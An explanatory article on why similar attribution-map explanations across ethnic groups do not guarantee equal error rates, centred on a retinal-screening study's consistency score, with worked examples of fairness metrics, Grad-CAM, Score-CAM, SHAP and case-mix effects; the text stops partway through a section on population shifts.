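# When a model's explanations look alike across demographic groups but its error rates differ

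## What does it mean for explanations to match and decisions to differ?

In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) tested a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The model detected 77% of the diseased images from patients of Indian origin but only 54% of those from Caucasian patients. The similarity of the model's explanations between ethnic groups varied by just 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

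The explanations were attribution maps, which give each part of an image a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Explanation consistency is how similar one model's explanations are across demographic groups. A performance gap is a difference between groups in a measure such as the share of disease cases the model detects. Researchers and hospitals use attribution maps to check that a model relies on signs of disease rather than, say, a label at the edge of an X-ray. Extending that check to fairness assumes that a model that uses the same parts of the image in every group will perform equally well for every group.

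The retinal result contradicts that expectation, partly because the two measurements use different information. A performance measure compares the model's decisions with the patients' true condition, while an attribution map is calculated from the model and the image alone. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, makes the converse point that performance measures count correct predictions but don't show whether the grounds for them were clinically valid.

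### From an image to a decision

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of model in medical imaging, passes small filters over that grid, and each filter produces a feature map: a coarser grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. After many such layers the network condenses the feature maps into a list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. It multiplies each by a weight fixed in training and adds them up:

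score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. A last step converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which clinicians read as the probability of disease.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn probabilities into decisions, and the model then flags every patient whose probability reaches it. A lower threshold finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen for its medical consequences rather than as a statistical optimum. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one performed on a malignant tumour; at 40%, they accept up to three for every two.

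The following invented counts show what one model with one threshold might do in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 320 | 120 |
| Diseased, missed | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy, flagged | 30 | 40 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 570 | 760 |
| **Prevalence** | 40% | 20% |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 60% |
| **Specificity** | 95% | 95% |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share whom it does, which is 5% in both groups. Overall accuracy would almost entirely hide the difference in sensitivity. The model is right about 89% of group A and 88% of group B, because most patients in group B are healthy and the model classifies 95% of healthy patients correctly.

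The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it involves no threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

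Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients given a 30% probability of disease, about 30 in 100 should have it. The simplest check compares the average probability with the prevalence. If the model in the table gave group B an average probability of 14%, against a prevalence of 20%, it would underestimate that group's risk. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, and vice versa.

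### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity means the model's outputs have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, it requires P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B). The model in the table does not satisfy this, since it flags 35% of group A and 16% of group B.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this criterion. First, a clinic could satisfy it by flagging sick people in one group and healthy people in the other, as long as it flagged the same percentage of each group. Second, a perfect model violates it when prevalence differs between groups. With the counts above, a perfect model would flag 40% of one group and 20% of the other. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. A perfect model always meets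 this requirement. The model in the table doesn't, because its sensitivity differs between the groups, although its false-positive rate is the same.

A model that satisfies equalized odds can still fail other fairness criteria. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), restates the known result that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration cannot all hold at once when prevalence differs between groups.

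Hardt and colleagues call both criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, group and true outcome, and not on the features or how the model combines them. Two situations with quite different relations between features, group and outcome can produce identical statistics, and no oblivious test can distinguish them. Equal error rates therefore don't show whether a model uses the same evidence in every group.

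### How methods assign contributions

Class activation mapping methods start from the feature maps of a late layer, where the network has combined edges and textures into larger patterns but still keeps their positions in the image. The methods differ in how they weight each feature map.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses gradients to map the places in an image that raise the score for a disease. The gradient is how much that score would change if a value in a feature map rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over all positions in a feature map gives that map's weight. The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the places that push the score up. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper, which software stretches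 over the image.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) stopped using gradients in *Score-CAM* after finding that some feature maps with high gradient weights contributed little to the output. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and uses it to mask the image, which stays visible where the feature map is high and fades elsewhere. The network scores the masked image, and the change in score from a baseline image determines the feature map's weight. The finished attribution map is again the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values removed.

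For tables of patient data, the common choice is the Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory that Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned into the method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Suppose a model's average risk estimate is 10%. The estimate rises to 30% if we know only that a patient has high blood sugar, to 20% if we know only that the patient has high blood pressure, and to 50% if we know both. If blood sugar comes first, it adds 20 points and blood pressure adds another 20. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 points and blood sugar adds 30. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, which are 25 points for blood sugar and 15 for blood pressure. They sum to the 40-point difference between this patient's estimate and the base value of 10%. SHAP values sum to this difference for any number of features. For a linear model with independent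 features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

Researchers usually rescale attribution maps before comparing them. Djoumessi and Berens divided each map by its own total, so that its values add up to one. This makes maps from different images comparable but removes information about the strength of the evidence. If one patient's map assigns 8 units to one lesion and 2 to another, and a second patient's map assigns 4 and 1, both maps become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, even though the first patient's score may be above the decision threshold and the second's below it. Shapley values in their original units keep this information, because they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

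### Similarity, fidelity and robustness

Authors who write about fair or stable explanations may have any of three properties in mind, and the names overlap.

Explanation consistency measures how similar explanations are between groups, and there is more than one way to measure this. Djoumessi and Berens averaged the explanation maps within each group and compared the averages. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) paired people with their most similar counterparts in the other group and tested whether the SHAP values of the two matched sets differed. Pairing is closer to what most people mean by treating like cases alike, because a plain average also reflects case mix, the blend of mild, severe, easy and hard cases within a group.

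Differences in case mix can explain much of the gap in explanation quality between groups. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared attribution maps for cancers in dense and non-dense breasts. The maps located calcifications less well than solid masses, and calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts but 31.8% in non-dense breasts. Such differences in case mix accounted for about half or more of each gap in map quality. The same problem arises whenever ethnic groups arrive at a clinic with different stages of disease, although breast density itself is not a demographic attribute.

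Equal fidelity is a separate matter. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and a fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of this gap. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to test fidelity, which is to leave the features that the explanation ranks highest unchanged, add noise to all the others and see how far the prediction moves. If it moves a lot, the explanation missed something important.

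Dai and colleagues illustrate the danger with a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name or the patient's postal code. If the explanations reveal this for men but show fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule the model for men and trust it for women. Similar explanations don't prevent such errors, because two groups can receive the same wrong map. A difference between maps also doesn't show which group has the worse one. Jaheen notes that finding out requires an independent record of where the lesion is, and that even when a map marks the lesion correctly, the classifier may rely on something else.

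Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found that perturbations with little or no effect on a prediction could substantially alter its explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, use robustness to compare groups. They add noise to a person's data, mask some features at random and total the changes in the feature contributions. They convert this total into a stability score, 1/(1 + change), and for two groups the measure is the difference between their average scores. Both groups can have perfectly robust explanations even if one group's explanations have nothing in common with the other's.

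An audit that uses explanations to promise equal performance would need to address three properties: similarity, fidelity and robustness. Similarity concerns whether the same evidence can lead to different error rates, and when explanations differ along with performance. Fidelity determines whether explanations are equally accurate for every group, whether a reader can tell from them that a model relies on race, and whether a language model's written reasons include the factors that changed its answer. Robustness covers only part of a change in population. A new hospital brings different patients and equipment, which is a bigger change than a little noise, so explanations and their similarity between groups may both change.

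### The four combinations

Explanations can be the same or different between groups, and so can error rates. All four pairings are possible, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Explanations | Error rates | Hypothetical clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A pneumonia model relies on cloudy areas of the lung in women and men, and detects 85% of cases in both. |
| Same | Different | A model for lung nodules relies on the nodule in every patient. Nodules in one group are fainter and more often score below the threshold, so it detects 85% in one group and 65% in the other. |
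| Different | Same | A sepsis model relies mainly on fever in younger adults and on low blood pressure in older ones, and detects 80% of cases in both. |
| Different | Different | A skin-cancer model relies on the lesion in light-skinned patients and on a surgeon's pen mark in dark-skinned patients. It detects 90% of cancers in the first group and 60% in the second, where many lesions have no mark. |

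The pen mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. A case in the top row could also involve a shortcut. If the pneumonia model relied on a hospital's label on the images for both sexes, its explanations would match, and its error rates might too until it was used on images without the hospital's label. Explanations that differ between groups are not necessarily a fault. Sepsis can present differently in old age, and a model that did not account for this might do worse.

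*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) also found mixed cases in real models. Similar explanations for similar people often went together with fair outcomes, but some models were fair in one respect and unfair in the other. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in one synthetic and six real datasets. Bias in the data and unequal use of features each produced unequal outcomes, and the two effects could add up or cancel out. They measured outcomes by demographic parity, so the result concerns who receives a positive decision and bears only indirectly on missed disease.

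*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) reports that a model's departure from equalized odds (equal error rates across groups) accounted for 5.9% of the variance in how much its explanations differed between groups. The association was statistically significant but weak. The figure comes from a linear fit, which could miss a more complicated relationship.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, show how different explanations can produce similar outputs. When the last layer of a network is linear, as in the score formula above, each internal feature contributes its weight times its value. Among patients with the same true condition, the difference between a group's average score and the overall average then equals the sum of the signed differences in average contributions. If one feature adds 0.3 more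 for a group than for patients overall and another adds 0.3 less, these differences cancel, and the average scores match even though the features contribute differently. In models for skin lesions and glaucoma that the researchers had trained to equalize outputs, between 63% and 83% of the disparity in contributions cancelled in this way.

Among patients with the same true condition, if every contribution has the same average in both groups, measured in its original units, then by the same equation the average scores must also match. Sensitivity can still differ, because it depends on the share of diseased patients who score below the threshold, not on their average score. If researchers have rescaled the attribution maps to sum to one, the average scores can differ too.

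## What did the retinal screening study find?

Djoumessi and Berens used photographs from EyePACS, a telemedicine programme that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy. Each photograph comes with a grade from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and most come with the patient's ethnicity. After discarding poor-quality images, the researchers had 90,595 left. They used 70% to train the model, 15% to choose its best version and 15% to test it. They kept all of each patient's images in the same part.

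The researchers used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to recognize general visual patterns in everyday photographs. They trained it further to separate healthy eyes (grade 0) from eyes with any retinopathy (grades 1 to 4), which depends on finding subtle early lesions. They repeated this training three times from different random starting points, averaged the results, and compared the five largest ethnic groups.

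| Group | Images | Prevalence | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 53,960 | 21.9% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| African descent | 5,097 | 29.4% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Indian origin | 3,341 | 45.5% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Caucasian | 9,542 | 18.1% | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Asian | 3,995 | 16.5% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The model rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about four in ten diseased images across all patients. The paper's text gives the highest sensitivity as 0.83, but this must be an error, because only the table's 0.77 fits the 23-point gap that the researchers report.

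The groups differed in how advanced their disease was, which may account for part of the gap in sensitivity. Group size doesn't explain the gap. Latin American patients supplied more images than the other four groups combined, yet the model's sensitivity for them was the second lowest. Prevalence alone doesn't explain it either, since the Asian group had the lowest prevalence and the second-highest sensitivity.

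Sensitivity varied little between the three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.023, but this doesn't measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. The test set held about 260 diseased images from Caucasian patients and 230 from patients of Indian origin, so the 23-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, and somewhat more if several images came from the same patient. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that some gap between the best and worst group would appear by chance even if the model performed equally well for everyone. However, chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large.

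An earlier study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), also found differences between ethnic groups in EyePACS data. Its model assigned each image one of the five grades and was right for 81% to 90% of images, depending on ethnicity. These figures measure accuracy rather than sensitivity, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

### The Explanation Consistency Score

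To compare explanations, Djoumessi and Berens made two attribution maps for each image, one with Score-CAM and one with SmoothGradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that averages gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the image. Each map is a 16-by-16 grid of squares. They rescaled each map to sum to one, then averaged the maps within each ethnic group, square by square.

They compared the average maps of two groups with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If P and Q are the two average maps and M is the map halfway between them, then

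JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where each sum runs over all the squares. The divergence is 0 if the maps are identical. With base-2 logarithms it is 1 if they have no square in common. The Explanation Consistency Score is

ECS(P, Q) = 1 − JS(P, Q)

so a higher score means more similar maps.

Suppose the maps had only four squares, with P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The map halfway between them is M = (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15). The two middle squares contribute nothing, because P and Q agree there. The other two give:

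- for P: 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.35) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) = 0.0186
- for Q: 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.15) = 0.0163

Half of each adds up to 0.0174, so the score is about 0.98, even though a tenth of the weight is in a different square.

A group's overall score is the average of its scores against the other four groups. To reduce the effect of case mix, the researchers repeated the calculation separately for grade 1 and grade 2, comparing only patients at the same stage.

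The divergence does not account for distance. Moving some weight to an empty neighbouring square lowers the score as much as moving it to an empty square on the far side of the retina. The researchers mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative, which measures how far the weight would have to move to turn one map into the other.

### What a score of 0.90 means

The meaning of a particular score depends on two details of the calculation. One is the base of the logarithm, which Djoumessi and Berens don't state. They describe a score that runs from 0 to 1, which fits base 2. With natural logarithms, the divergence could not exceed 0.69, so the score could not fall below 0.31.

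The score also depends on whether the code takes a square root. The published formula does not, but SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a function for this calculation that returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. Subtracting that function's result from one would give 0.89 for the four-square example, instead of 0.98. A score of 0.90 therefore means a divergence of 0.10 under the published formula, but only 0.01 if the code subtracts the square root.

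The square root makes a large difference in practice. For example, two groups' maps might differ only in how the weight divides between the left and right halves of the image. With base-2 logarithms, they score 0.90 under the published formula if one group has 68% of the weight on the left and the other has 32%. Most people would not call those maps nearly identical. With the square root, the maps must be much closer to score 0.90, with 56% of the weight on the left for one group and 44% for the other.

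### The consistency results

All the scores were high. The last column below is a separate check of how similar individual maps were to their own group's average.

| Group | Score-CAM | SmoothGradCAM++ | Grade 1 only (Score-CAM) | Within group (Score-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| African descent | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Indian origin | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
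| Caucasian | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Djoumessi and Berens found that sensitivity differed by up to 23 points between groups, while consistency differed by up to 0.03 with both attribution methods. They conclude that the model relies on broadly similar visual evidence in every group.

The range of 0.03 is weak support for that conclusion because it measures how much the groups' average scores differ, not how much their maps differ. If every pair of groups scored 0.50, each group's average would be 0.50 and the range would be zero, although the maps would be very different. The relevant evidence is the level of the scores, around 0.90, but these are averages over four comparisons. The researchers don't report the score for the Indian-origin and Caucasian groups, the comparison that matters most for the sensitivity gap.

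Consistency was lower for grade 1, the earliest stage of disease. Grade 1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 with Score-CAM and from 0.77 to 0.82 with SmoothGradCAM++. Grade 2 scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 with Score-CAM and from 0.81 to 0.86 with SmoothGradCAM++. The researchers suggest that explanations become more stable as lesions become easier to see. The Score-CAM range for grade 1 is 0.08, well over twice the range in the main result. Grade 1 is also the most important stage for an early screening model to detect.

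Small samples may account for some of that spread. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias in estimating the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a limited sample, in that case of words. Two small samples from the same source usually differ somewhat, so the estimated divergence tends to be too high. The same logic applies to average attribution maps. Before the researchers removed the images that the model missed, the test set held only about 50 grade-1 images from Asian patients, the group with the lowest grade-1 score, and nearly 900 from Latin American patients, the group with the highest. The bias lowers consistency, so it can't explain why the scores are high overall, and the Asian group's maps may resemble the others more closely than the score of 0.79 indicates.

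### A missing reference point

It is hard to tell whether 0.90 is high without knowing what a model with a known problem would score, and the study includes no such control. Almost any model may well score high, because Djoumessi and Berens cropped every photograph to the same circular field, structures such as the optic disc tend to appear in similar places, and averaging many maps removes much of the detail particular to each. The averaged maps for two groups could therefore look alike even if the model relied on different details in each group.

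One useful control would be to shuffle the ethnicity labels among the test images many times and recalculate the scores, which would show how much they vary when the groups differ only by chance. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of demographic bias in AI image generators, used this control for its Jensen–Shannon scores, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times for each of 360 combinations of generator, object and demographic group. The real difference was larger than chance would produce, at p < 0.01, in 269 of the 360 combinations, but in only 18 of the 72 for one generator, SDXL.

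Shuffling can show that a difference is real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. To check its size, researchers could train a model with a deliberate flaw, for example by adding a small mark to diseased images from one ethnic group so that the model learns to rely on the mark only in that group. A score of 0.90 would be reassuring if this flawed model scored 0.60, but if it scored 0.88, the metric would barely detect the kind of problem it is meant to find.

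### The images the model got wrong

Djoumessi and Berens calculated the scores only from images that the model classified correctly. They reasoned that errors can have many causes, which would make comparisons between groups harder to interpret. They list this choice as a limitation and say that failures specific to one group remain unexplored.

The comparison excluded the diseased test images that the model missed, about 120 from Caucasian patients and about 50 from patients of Indian origin. This seriously limits what the comparison can show about the sensitivity gap, because the gap consists of these missed cases. The remaining diseased images all contained enough evidence for the model's score to reach the threshold, so some similarity between their maps is to be expected.

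The missed images might have had very different maps from the detected cases, with the weight on a blood vessel or a reflection instead of a lesion. Or they might have had the same kind of map but a lower score. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the study's results can't distinguish them.

It is also unclear how many healthy eyes the overall scores include. The text refers to correctly classified test images in general, while the published average maps show only diseased eyes. If healthy eyes were included, they would make up about 89% of the Caucasian maps and 59% of the Indian-origin maps, so the comparison would depend heavily on images without disease. The separate scores for grades 1 and 2 avoid this problem because every image at those grades shows retinopathy.

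### What the average map leaves out

Lesions in diabetic retinopathy can appear almost anywhere on the retina, so an average map is hard to interpret. Suppose lesions are equally common in each quarter of the retina, and in one group the model puts all its weight on a single lesion in each image. In another group, it spreads its weight evenly over every image. The average map by quarter is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for both groups. Their consistency score is a perfect 1, even though the model finds the lesion in one group and ignores it in the other.

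Djoumessi and Berens anticipated part of this problem and measured how similar each individual map was to the average for its group. In the example above, this within-group score would be 0.45 for the first group and 1 for the second, which would expose the difference. In the study, the within-group scores were close together, from 0.53 to 0.57 with Score-CAM and from 0.43 to 0.50 with SmoothGradCAM++. The researchers conclude that differences in variability are unlikely to explain the high consistency between groups, and these scores support that conclusion.

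The check can't detect every difference, though. If the model relied on lesions in one group and on harmless specks in another, and both could appear anywhere, the average maps would match and so would the within-group scores. The within-group scores are also far lower than the between-group scores, which means a typical patient's map resembles the average for their own group much less than the group averages resemble one another. Averaging therefore removes most of the variation in the model's explanations before the groups are compared.

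The attribution map's coarse grid removes more detail. The researchers resized each photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, so each square covers 32 by 32 pixels. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of retinopathy, may be only a few pixels wide at that size. A lesion and a nearby blood vessel can fall in the same square, and the map would then look the same whichever one the model relied on. The researchers acknowledge that the resolution may hide fine differences.

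Score-CAM also located lesions poorly in *Soft-CAM* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers. They used 65 retinal photographs in which clinicians had marked the lesions. They divided each photograph into small patches and counted how many of the 15 patches ranked highest by an attribution method overlapped a marked lesion. For a ResNet-50 trained on the same task of separating healthy from diseased eyes, 22% of Score-CAM's top patches overlapped a lesion, compared with 37% of Grad-CAM's. The share was 52% for a redesigned network that calculates its prediction directly from its own map. Score-CAM had the lowest share of the seven methods tested, although no method could reach 100% on an eye with only a few small lesions.

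That test used a different set of photographs and did not include SmoothGradCAM++, but it still weakens the claim about similar visual evidence. If most of the highest-ranked areas contain no lesion, two groups can have similar Score-CAM maps even if the model did not rely on the same signs of disease in both.

### A correlation from five groups

Djoumessi and Berens also tested whether explanation consistency correlated with performance across the five groups. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the groups in the same order and −1 if the orders are exactly opposite. It was −0.80 for Score-CAM and −0.60 for SmoothGradCAM++. The results were the same for AUC and sensitivity because both measures put the groups in the same order. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

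With only five groups, almost no rank correlation could have been statistically significant. There are 120 ways to order five items. Lane works through this case in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* and finds that even a correlation of 0.90 has a two-tailed p-value of 0.084. Only a perfect correlation, in either direction, falls below 0.05. The same method gives p-values of about 0.13 for −0.80 and 0.35 for −0.60.

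The paper's abstract reports "no significant association" between consistency and the differences in performance. This is correct, but it is not evidence that the two are unrelated, because the test would usually have missed even a strong relationship. The researchers acknowledge this in the body of the paper, where they write that there were too few groups to provide meaningful evidence.

Both correlations are negative, so the model's explanations tended to be slightly less consistent for the groups on which it performed better. If that pattern were real, an auditor who treated low consistency as a warning sign would have investigated the wrong groups. The Asian group had the lowest consistency under both methods, but the model detected 68% of that group's diseased images, compared with 54% for the Caucasian group.

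Adding more ethnic groups would help only a little, since few datasets have enough patients in more than a handful of groups. The researchers instead propose studying the variation between individual images. The five groups supplied about 11,000 test images, and an image-level analysis could include the diseased eyes that the model missed.

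## How can the same evidence produce different error rates?

Rescaled attribution maps can be identical for two patients who receive different decisions. Suppose a model's score is the sum of three contributions, and the model flags anyone who scores 3 or more. The table shows the contributions for two patients who both have the disease, rescaled in three common ways.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
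|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Score | 4 | 2 |
| Decision | Flagged | Missed |
| Divided by the total | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Divided by the largest value | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The evidence for patient 2 is half as strong everywhere, and all three kinds of rescaling hide this.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) explains that in class activation mapping, the method from which Grad-CAM developed, the network's score for a class is the average of the values in its raw map for that class, so anyone with the raw map can recover the score. Researchers then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, and the average no longer equals the score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a single extreme value can squeeze all the others into a narrow range, so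 that most of the displayed map looks equally important.

Rescaling is reasonable for comparing attribution methods on the same image, because the methods produce values on very different scales. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, takes the absolute value of every contribution and stretches each map to run from 0 to 1. This causes trouble in comparisons between images, because the highest value in a map becomes 1 even if it is only noise. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tests this on 200 images with an added tag and 200 without. On the images without the tag, maps rescaled by their own minimum and maximum were substantially brighter than maps rescaled using common bounds for all images.

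Grad-CAM and Score-CAM also discard evidence against disease, because they set negative totals to zero. If one patient's contributions are 2.5, 1 and 0, and another's are 2.5, 1 and −1, their scores are 3.5 and 2.5, and only the first patient is above the threshold. But both maps are 2.5, 1 and 0, even before rescaling.

The same thing can happen to a whole group. Suppose five diseased patients in group A score 6, 5, 4.4, 3.6 and 2, and five in group B have the same contributions multiplied by 0.75. Group B's scores are 4.5, 3.75, 3.3, 2.7 and 1.5. With a threshold of 3, the model detects four patients in group A but only three in group B. Their rescaled maps match patient by patient, so the consistency score used in the retinal study would be a perfect 1.

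If the healthy patients' scores in group B were also 25% lower, the model would still rank patients equally well within each group, so the AUC would be the same in both. Only the threshold's position relative to each group's scores would differ. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (Peeters, Rommes and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern of this kind in a commercial system from MONA.health, tested on EyePACS images with one fixed threshold. The AUC was higher for Caucasian patients (96.4%) than for Asian (95.3%) or African patients (94.8%), yet the system detected only 84.0% of the Caucasian patients who needed referral, compared with 90.7% of all patients who needed it. In the retinal study, by contrast, Caucasian patients had both the lowest AUC and the lowest sensitivity, so lower scores across the whole group can't fully explain the lower sensitivity.

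### Case mix

A group's sensitivity is an average of the model's sensitivity at each stage of disease, weighted by how many of the group's diseased patients are at that stage. Suppose a model detects 40% of mild cases and 85% of moderate ones, whatever group the patient belongs to. If 30% of a group's cases are mild, its sensitivity is

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.715

and if 50% are mild, it is

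0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.625.

The gap is 9 points, even though the model is equally sensitive for every group at each stage. The maps could also match, highlighting the lesions in both groups, because a small lesion can dominate a rescaled map even when the model's score stays below the threshold.

Disease severity can strongly affect how often commercial screening systems detect retinopathy. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight systems run on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. All eight gave a positive result for at least 96.7% of patients with moderate-to-severe non-proliferative retinopathy, the stage before abnormal new blood vessels grow. For mild retinopathy without maculopathy (damage near the centre of vision), the figure ranged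 from 44.1% to 96.6%. The English screening programme does not refer these mild cases to hospital, so missing them matters less there than it would for a model meant to find any retinopathy.

Mild retinopathy with maculopathy requires referral and made up 76% of the referable cases, so each system's overall sensitivity depended largely on how well it detected them. MONA.health's system detected 79.9% of these cases and about 98% of the more severe ones, which gives the reported overall sensitivity of 84.2%. In a clinic where only half the referable cases were mild, the same detection rates would give 89%.

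Rudnicka and colleagues also found that most of the variation between demographic groups came from the mild cases with maculopathy. Within one system, sensitivity for these cases typically varied by less than 5 percentage points between groups, though it varied by up to 16 points between age groups. For the more severe grades, it typically varied by less than 2 points.

In the retinal study, grade 1 made up 31% of diseased images in the Indian-origin group and between 46% and 50% in the other four groups. The table applies the invented detection rates from above, 40% for grade 1 and 85% for all higher grades, to each group's actual mix of grades.

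| Group | Grade 1 share of diseased images | Sensitivity expected from the mix | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian origin | 31% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Caucasian | 46% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Asian | 49% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Latin American | 49% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| African descent | 50% | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The mix of disease grades correctly predicts that sensitivity is highest for the Indian-origin group, but it explains only 7 of the 23 points between that group and the Caucasian group. The remaining 16 points are about twice the margin of sampling error. The mix also predicts the wrong order for the other groups. Caucasian patients had a slightly smaller share of grade 1 images than Asian patients, so the model's sensitivity should have been higher for them, but it was 14 points lower. That difference has a margin of error of about 11 points because the test set had only about 100 diseased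 images from Asian patients.

The mix of grades could explain a sensitivity gap of less than 15 percentage points, and this limit doesn't depend on the invented rates. The share of grade 1 images differs by 15 points between the Indian-origin and Caucasian groups. If the model detected each grade equally well in both groups, the gap could reach 15 points only if the model missed every grade 1 eye and caught every other diseased eye. But it did detect some grade 1 eyes, since Djoumessi and Berens compared their maps. Reporting sensitivity by grade within each ethnic group would show how much the mix explains.

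The rest of the gap could come from differences within a grade. One patient with grade 1 retinopathy may have several clear lesions and another a single faint one. Djoumessi and Berens mention differences in how the disease appears and in the images themselves as possible causes. Standard categories of difficulty may not capture such differences. Parikh, Das and Feragen found this in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), using a model that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 if the model's outline matches the reference outline exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. The model was less accurate for women aged 40 or under than for those aged 55 or over. Giving each age group the same number of easy cases (143) and hard ones (206) only reduced the gap from 0.040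 to 0.036. Tumours in the younger women were on average 66% larger and varied more in size, so hard cases in the two groups were not equivalent.

### When a population difference explains a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain when a difference between populations can account for a performance gap. They show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups that differ in their features or in how common the outcome is, so a gap alone doesn't prove that someone built the model badly.

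Their test uses a control variable, such as disease severity. The variable explains the gap if, among patients with the same value of it, scores and true outcomes have the same joint distribution in every group. Which variable can do this depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe several idealized cases, and three of them are useful here:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different features, but the same features imply the same risk in each. The features explain the gap, provided the model doesn't use group membership as an input.
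- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in all of them. The true label explains the gap, again for a model that doesn't use group membership.
- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common but looks different. Neither the features nor the label explains the gap.

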